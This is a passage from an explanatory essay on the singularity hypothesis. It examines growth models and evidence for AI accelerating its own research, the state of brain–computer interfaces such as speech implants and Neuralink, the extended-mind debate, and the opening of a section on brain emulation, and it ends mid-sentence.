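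The third premise contains Good's loop and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain shrinks by half each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, even though every generation improves on its designer.

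Chalmers says each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a natural disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Diminishing returns are a separate problem because they would make the proportionality thesis false. Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and in his later reply to 26 commentaries he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

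In an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had given a talk on the argument without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice. These comparisons are enough to rank minds, but they don't provide the scale that the proportionality thesis needs, on which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would have a definite meaning.

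The argument is also compatible with slower change than its reputation suggests. Prinz (2013) points out that Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones. All three premises could therefore be true without anyone living through a sudden jump.

### A growth model

Economists avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by asking how fast software improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the level of AI software by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. If a new method needs half as much, the level has doubled. A standard model of research makes the growth rate of this level, *A*, depend on two things:

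growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is above zero and research effort stays fixed, growth keeps slowing.

With human researchers, *R* grows as fast as companies hire and equip them. In the long run, software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is called the returns to research, *r*. It is roughly the number of times the software level doubles each time the research effort behind it doubles.

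Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. In the simplest case, *R* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. The table shows the results for β = 1, with time measured in units of the first doubling time.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | All doublings |
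|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20.2 | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 | Half as long | 2.0 | 2 |

If *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If it is below 1, AI keeps improving itself, but each round of improvement takes longer than the last. So Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on the value of *r*, which he had no way of knowing.

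Even with *r* above 1, the jump need not be sudden. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the efficiency of AI software triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months. At that constant rate, a thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years. If progress started at that rate and accelerated with *r* = 1.2, it would take 3.7 years.

A jump could also happen with *r* below 1, because handing research over to machines might suddenly add a lot of research effort. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and effort suddenly rises tenfold. The first doubling then takes about five weeks instead of 7.6 months. Each later doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, but the thousandfold gain is still complete in about two years. People living through it would probably call it an explosion, even though progress was slowing throughout.

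### Do ideas get too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He takes it to mean that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement and lead to a discontinuity in human history. He doubts this mainly because progress in most fields becomes harder as the easier discoveries run out. The standard example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

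This is a good objection to the proportionality thesis as Chalmers states it, but it is weaker against the growth model, which already includes the problem as β. In Bloom's own example, chip density doubled roughly every two years for more than four decades, or about twenty times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The returns to research (*r*) were therefore around 5, although ideas were becoming much harder to find. Chips are hardware, so this doesn't give us the value of *r* for AI software, but it does show that *r* can be above 1 even while ideas are getting harder to find.

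Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in playing strength. The pattern is similar for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests of AI systems. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, whether the starting score is low or high. But linear gains are enough for an explosion if each extra point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage, so settling the objection requires measuring that percentage.

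Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In the model, β would rise as the work advances, so an *r* above 1 today could fall below 1 later.

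Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complicated than it looks, because the genome that specifies its design contains fairly little information and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. A simpler answer may be that companies have since built very capable systems by training large networks on data, without first working out how the brain works. The brake may still apply to AI research itself, because nobody fully understands the systems that the next generation has to improve on.

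### Can research outrun its computers?

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which requires computers. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting for a free machine. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. The table shows total research effort under three assumptions, starting with one unit each of labour and computing and keeping computing fixed as labour grows.

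| Labour multiplied by | Poor substitutes: 2*LE*/(*L* + *E*) | In between: √(*LE*) | Perfect substitutes: (*L* + *E*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 5,000 |

In the first column, AI researchers can at most double the research effort, however many there are. The middle column allows unlimited gains, but research effort grows only with the square root of the software level. Growth therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 2, and at *r* = 1.2 it now slows down.

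In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which column is closest to the truth. They looked at how AI companies changed their use of staff and experimental computing when the relative price of the two changed. If a company buys many more chips per researcher whenever chips become cheaper relative to salaries, one can probably replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

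Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, both inputs grow with *A* and the threshold for *r* goes back to 1. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but not if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because those models keep growing.

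There is some evidence that the benefit of better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the level of algorithmic progress and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the company also gets more chips. But they also suggest that the pattern may reflect what companies looked for. Companies expected to have plenty of computing power, so they sought methods that would use it. Researchers short of chips might have found different ones.

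Some research also has to wait for physical processes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues against a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as one lasting minutes, hours or days. In the paper's simulation, an agent picks hypotheses and tests them. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that picks the best available hypothesis nine times in ten can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one that does so one time in ten and otherwise guesses. In the simulated runs, it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

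The ceiling follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as skill in choosing among hypotheses. A better scientist might also invent a quicker test, or work out the answer from existing data without a new test. Luuk also says the bottleneck is weak in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. His argument therefore gives more reason to think that superhuman AI would take time to develop new medicines or materials than to think that it would take long to arrive.

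### What are the returns to AI research?

Historical estimates of β are consistently above zero, for AI software as well as for older technologies, so a fixed research effort would bring slower and slower progress. Estimates of *r* differ. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of about 1, which is the border.

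The figure is uncertain because published estimates of software progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, those estimates imply values of *r* between about 0.8 and 2.1.

An *r* of 1 would be enough for steady growth if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how strong the loop is now. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute, and derive a condition for it:

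*r* × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

The last term is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch index. With *r* = 1, the middle term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

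The paper estimates the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point, well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and labour is only one part of research. They also expect the effect per point to grow as the models improve.

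The conclusion is sensitive to *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the 9 per cent estimate exceeds it. But companies have recently put much more computing into AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would make *r* smaller.

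### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but rating errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

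Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It would go no faster if people spent the time they saved checking Claude's work. But an assistant that leads no projects can still speed up all of them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up work before fully automating it.

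Output figures have a similar problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. That would not necessarily make the models improve faster, because researchers' work still depends on experiments and decisions that coding agents may not speed up.

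### Is progress speeding up because of it?

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

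METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

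Part of the speed-up has other possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That change in method can be explained without a feedback loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR accepted that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up at Anthropic, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

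Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the size of the effect ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR: the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models, was 1.7.

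Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. Outsiders can't check what was removed, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability depends on software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, as in the middle column of the earlier table, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also run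 out sooner at the higher pace, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are strikingly close, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra's figure would be quite different if experimental computing mattered more or less than labour.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is compounding. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation assumes that *r* is 1 and that each 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by 0.56 per cent (9 per cent a point, times 6.5). That extra effort improves software by another 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on, up to a finite total of about 2.3 per cent. A loop well below the threshold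 would therefore eventually make software improve more than twice as fast as it would without the loop, and the pace would then settle.

So METR's result doesn't show whether the loop is running away. To find out, we would need to see whether the pace keeps rising while staff and computing grow at their usual rates. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further gains over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the study.

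Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models already had. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

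### How far would a jump go?

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the model would reach infinity, but *r* need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own design that it is good at improving and then stalls on the rest.

Suppose training needs two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The other will still need as much computing power as before, so training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. Some methods of improvement also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Progress that is limited in these ways could still begin with every sign of an explosion, including shorter and shorter doubling times.

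AI progress also faces more general limits, such as how many chips a company can buy and how much power it has to run them. AI could help raise these limits, because companies can earn more from better AI and spend the money on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller version of their model, where it makes acceleration easier to sustain. It is much slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and power stations.

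A limited jump could still produce Chalmers's AI++, because a mind can be far beyond ours without being infinitely capable. But the jump might be narrow. The loop requires only the skills that improve AI software, and a computer can check the results of most of that work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics quickly while progress remained slow in fields where answers are harder to check.

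## How far can a living brain be joined to a computer?

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines requires a very good connection between brains and computers, as well as a jump in machine intelligence. The closest existing technology is the brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from a nervous system, writes signals into it, or does both. The best of these devices now let people who have lost their speech hold conversations and keep their jobs, but they fall far short of what Kurzweil and Vinge had in mind.

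### What Kurzweil and Vinge proposed

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots (nanobots) will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly link the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles language, planning and abstract thought. Kurzweil sees it as a hierarchy that recognises simple patterns at the bottom and abstract ones at the top, and he expects the cloud to add further levels. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he argues that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter, and that the cloud would remove this limit. Thinking would feel as it does now, except that answers would appear in the mind without any typing.

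Nobody has built such a nanobot. It would have to fit through vessels barely wider than a red blood cell, find a source of power, sense and influence the neurons around it, and send signals out through the skull. Billions of them would have to do this at once without overheating the brain or blocking its blood supply.

Vinge estimated how much information a link between a brain and a computer might carry, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He thought a direct link into the brain was feasible at a low rate, because the brain can learn to use a connection even if the electrodes miss their exact targets. As little as 100 bits per second would greatly help people paralysed by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual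 system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

The optic nerve, however, is already used for vision. Vinge thought it would be far harder to add a fast connection alongside the brain's existing paths, and his only suggestion was to have the hardware in place while an embryo's brain was developing, starting with animals. If he was right, the strongest form of amplification would not be available to anyone who is already an adult.

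### How an implant reads speech

Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with a man in his forties who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His speech was so slurred that even practised listeners caught only about seven words a minute. In a five-hour operation, surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the lips, tongue and jaw. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from the same man and three other people, and describe the early stages of the process in detail. It has four steps:

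1. Each electrode picks up the voltage around one or a few neurons, and the equipment samples it 30,000 times a second.
2. Neurons signal in spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Software filters out slower waves and counts how often the voltage swings past a set threshold in each window of 10 or 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the counts from all the electrodes to estimate which phoneme, or speech sound, the man is trying to make.
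4. Language models turn the phonemes into the likeliest words and sentences. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own reads them out.

The man trained the decoder by trying to say sentences shown on a screen, which gave the software the words that went with each stretch of brain activity. After 30 minutes of training, it decoded 99.6 per cent of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 50. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours, it decoded 90.2 per cent correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. The 256 electrodes supplied about 7.7 million voltage readings a second, from which the system produced roughly one word every two seconds.

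A brain-computer interface for speech reads instructions for speaking, which are only a small part of what goes on in a mind. Kunz and colleagues tested whether such a device could also read imagined speech. In their participants, imagining a word produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern that went with trying to say it. When three of them imagined whole sentences, a decoder working in real time got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong.

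The team also found traces of inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. But when people thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish. To protect privacy, the team designed the decoder to stay off until the user thinks of a keyword. In tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether the keyword had been thought 98.75 per cent of the time.

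### Why writing in is harder than reading out

A decoder that reads brain activity learns from examples with known answers, and a language model can correct many of its mistakes, but neither helps much with writing information into the brain. A pulse of current excites whatever neurons lie near the electrode, and engineers rarely know which pattern of activity would carry a particular meaning in a particular person's brain. Today's speech implants don't attempt to write to the brain. A 2026 review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, describes them as one-directional because they give the user no feedback through stimulation.

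Writing signals into the nervous system works best where its layout is simple enough for engineers to copy. The cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received, stimulates the hearing nerve with about two dozen electrodes at most. It succeeds because the inner ear arranges sounds in order of pitch and users learn to interpret the crude signal. Stimulating the cortex can also produce a sense of touch. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which this feedback improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

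Sight has been more difficult. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) judged retinal implants a failure because, after decades of work, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. That verdict now looks too harsh. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025, 26 of the 32 people followed for a year after receiving a newer chip, PRIMA, could read noticeably more of an eye chart than before. But the chip has only 378 pixels and replaces light-sensing cells that the patients had lost.

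The closest anyone has come to writing a memory is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. In 2018 Robert Hampson of Wake Forest University and colleagues tested one in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in place for treatment. The team fitted a mathematical model to predict firing in one part of the hippocampus from firing in the part before it when a patient remembered a picture correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new pictures, and memory scores rose by a little over a third. The stimulation helped patients remember pictures they were shown, but it did not give them memories of things they had never seen.

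Transferring skills between people is a further difficulty. Jiang points out that a pattern of brain activity copied from a pianist would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting errors. The pianist tuned their own through years of practice. Stimulation might speed up learning, but he sees no way to skip it. His argument doesn't cover facts and abstract concepts, which depend less on the body, and he leaves open whether a device could write those directly into the brain.

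### What people can do with implants

Speech decoding has improved quickly. The table gives results with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, starting with those from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023). Each speech result comes from one person, and the second, third and fourth rows concern the same man. The 2026 figures are from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026).

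| Study | Electrodes in motor cortex | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, trying to speak aloud | 256 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | 256 | 50 | 3.5% |

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. Carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect it, and he then used it for up to 19 hours at a stretch to talk to his family and do a full-time job. Card and colleagues report an average of 56 words a minute and an accuracy above 99 per cent, but he reached that accuracy when reading out set sentences at about half that speed. In everyday use the system got 53 per cent of his sentences completely right the first time, and he rated 92 per cent at least mostly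 correct, including those he had corrected himself. Because a language model produces the final wording, incorrect sentences can still sound like English. One that he marked as wrong mentioned "the premium waters for the anna doll".

His implant uses cables that pass through the skin, which companies are trying to avoid. The best known is Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, whose wireless implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin threads. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company had 21 participants by January 2026. After threads pulled back from the first patient's brain, Neuralink changed its methods, and it says 18 of the next 20 participants had a better signal. Several can move a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink also reports no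 serious adverse events caused by the device. These are the company's own figures, and no regulator has approved the implant for general use.

In October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent three days at the home of a participant who had lost his speech. By the end he could phone his wife in a synthetic voice. According to Tesla Mag, he could also think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies, would carry it out on his computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these were prototypes, that the company had tried them with only one person, and that it had published no detailed figures on their speed or reliability.

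Paradromics (2026), another maker of wireless implants, announced in September that its first participant had held a live phone call with her grandchildren. The company quotes two of her sentences that the system decoded without error, which is encouraging but gives little idea of its everyday accuracy. Synchron avoids opening the skull by putting a mesh tube with 16 electrodes into a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. In 2024 it reported that, within a year, none of the six people in its American trial had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device. The easier operation yields a coarser signal, which users mostly turn into clicks and simple selections.

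Merge Labs, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and to put no implants into brain tissue, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). It started in January 2026 with $252 million, part of it from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that OpenAI sees such interfaces as a more natural way for people to interact with AI. Merge Labs thinks of the project "in decades rather than years", which makes it hard to fit into Kurzweil's schedule for the 2030s.

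Ultrasound is attractive because electrodes reach so little of the brain. Aleph, a company working on this problem, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Its approach relies on active neurons drawing more blood, so a map of blood flow shows roughly where the brain is active. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed image of the vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. The image shows anatomy, and decoding thoughts from blood flow through the skull would be a further step. Blood flow also responds a second or more after neurons fire, which is slow for following speech.

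### Restoring a function and exceeding the normal range

Nearly everything in these trials is meant to restore lost abilities. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36. The fastest speech implant it covers managed 78, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Any of these implants can be life-changing for someone who can't speak or move. A healthy person would gain nothing from them, because she can already dictate to her phone at twice the speed of the best one. The cursor results roughly match ordinary mouse use, and the memory prosthesis raised patients' scores above their own earlier ones, though not necessarily above the healthy range.

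Enhancement may still be possible. These trials could hardly have shown it, because surgeons don't operate on healthy volunteers to test whether an implant makes them think faster. But we also can't assume that recent progress will continue at the same rate past the normal range. Jiang argues that the first gains are large because an implant bypasses damaged pathways, and a healthy person has no damage to bypass. Beyond that point, progress depends on how fast the user can form an intention and confirm it, and better electrodes may do little to speed up either.

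### If thought is slow, does a faster link help?

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, "because we have a bandwidth problem". On this view, the mind produces far more than people can type or say. Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through the senses but act on only about 10.

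The estimate counts how many distinguishable choices a person makes in a given time. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The exact force of each keystroke is left out because it doesn't change the text.

One might blame the fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that need almost no movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the right one in 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. Their other figures include these:

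| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" is therefore a loose average, and some of the spread comes from differences in how the estimates account for the predictability of language. But none of the activities reaches the 100 bits per second that Vinge proposed for his simplest link. His million bits per second would be about 100,000 times what a typist produces. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

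The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei finds the estimate convincing for conscious tasks, but he thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Walking over rough ground requires many small corrections that a typing test would not capture. An interface might use such signals to control an artificial limb, but it is less clear how they would help anyone think.

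Jiang raises a more serious doubt about the estimate. All the measurements come from people using an ordinary body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. He considers the size of that stream an open question. He also thinks a person would still have to choose which parts of it to express, since a word that comes to mind isn't yet something she wants to say. Neuralink's cursor results fit a limit near 10 bits per second, but also a device that hasn't improved enough yet. If speeds levelled off there while electrodes and decoders kept getting better, that would be good evidence for Zheng and Meister.

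### Adding processing as well as bandwidth

Kurzweil's supporters can answer that he wants to add computing power to the mind, not bandwidth. Even a very slow link can deliver the results of a great deal of computing. A chess position typically allows about 30 legal moves, so identifying the best one takes only about five bits. Anyone whose brain received those five bits from a strong chess program at each move could beat the world champion.

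She would win without understanding why, because the program would have done the thinking. A link that delivers only answers gives a person an excellent adviser. In Kurzweil's picture she would have the deeper thoughts herself, so the artificial part would need to help work out the answer.

The connection between the brain's two halves gives some idea of what joining a brain to a computer might take. The halves communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If each fibre carried that much, the two halves would exchange about two billion bits per second, although overlap between the signals would make the useful amount smaller. Surgeons have sometimes cut the bundle to treat severe epilepsy. In laboratory tests after the surgery, one half of the brain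 often can't report what only the other half has seen.

The figure of 10 bits per second measures the output of a whole person, so it is not an objection to merger in Kurzweil's sense, in which an artificial layer of cortex would exchange signals with the rest of the brain. Signals within the brain carry much more information and run in both directions, which makes the engineering harder. The artificial layer would have to write detailed information into the brain, which is what present devices do worst. Nobody knows how much slower a connection could be than the corpus callosum, which links the brain's two hemispheres, before the added layer became a separate adviser rather than part of the person's mind.

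### Do phones and AI assistants already count?

Altman argued in 2017 that the merger had already begun, citing phones, social media and search engines. Kurzweil also treats the phone as a forerunner of the brain's link to the cloud. The best philosophical case that the merger has begun is *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

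Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have accepted the information at some earlier time. By these tests, the contact list on a phone probably qualifies. A search engine meets them less well, because its user has usually never seen the results before and has to judge whether to believe them. The same is true of an AI assistant if its user is careful. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would come closer to meeting the condition of trust, but that probably wouldn't improve her thinking.

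The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. Otto's notebook stores marks on paper, and all the understanding happens in Otto. The objection is weaker for an AI system, which does much more with information than store it. But the more such a system works out for itself, the more it resembles a second thinker rather than part of the user's mind.

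Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument does little to support the singularity claim. On their account, even a paper notebook can be part of a mind, so people have been merging with their tools at least since the invention of writing, and human existence has continued. Their argument also makes the implant less important. When the Neuralink participant thinks of a task and Grok carries it out, the command comes straight from his brain, but he is still giving an order to a separate system, as he could have done by voice before he lost his speech.

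## Could a brain be copied or replaced, and would the person survive?

Implants add to the living brain, but some writers expect people to leave the brain behind altogether. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, means running a model of a particular brain on a computer. Gradual replacement means swapping the brain's parts one at a time for artificial parts that do the same job. Either would free a mind from its slow biological cells, provided that the mind survived the process. So far, researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fly's brain and about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's, and they are a very long way from modelling one person. Even a perfect model would leave open whether that person had survived or had died and left a copy.

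### From tissue to program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would have the memory or report that it had none.

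Making an emulation takes five steps:

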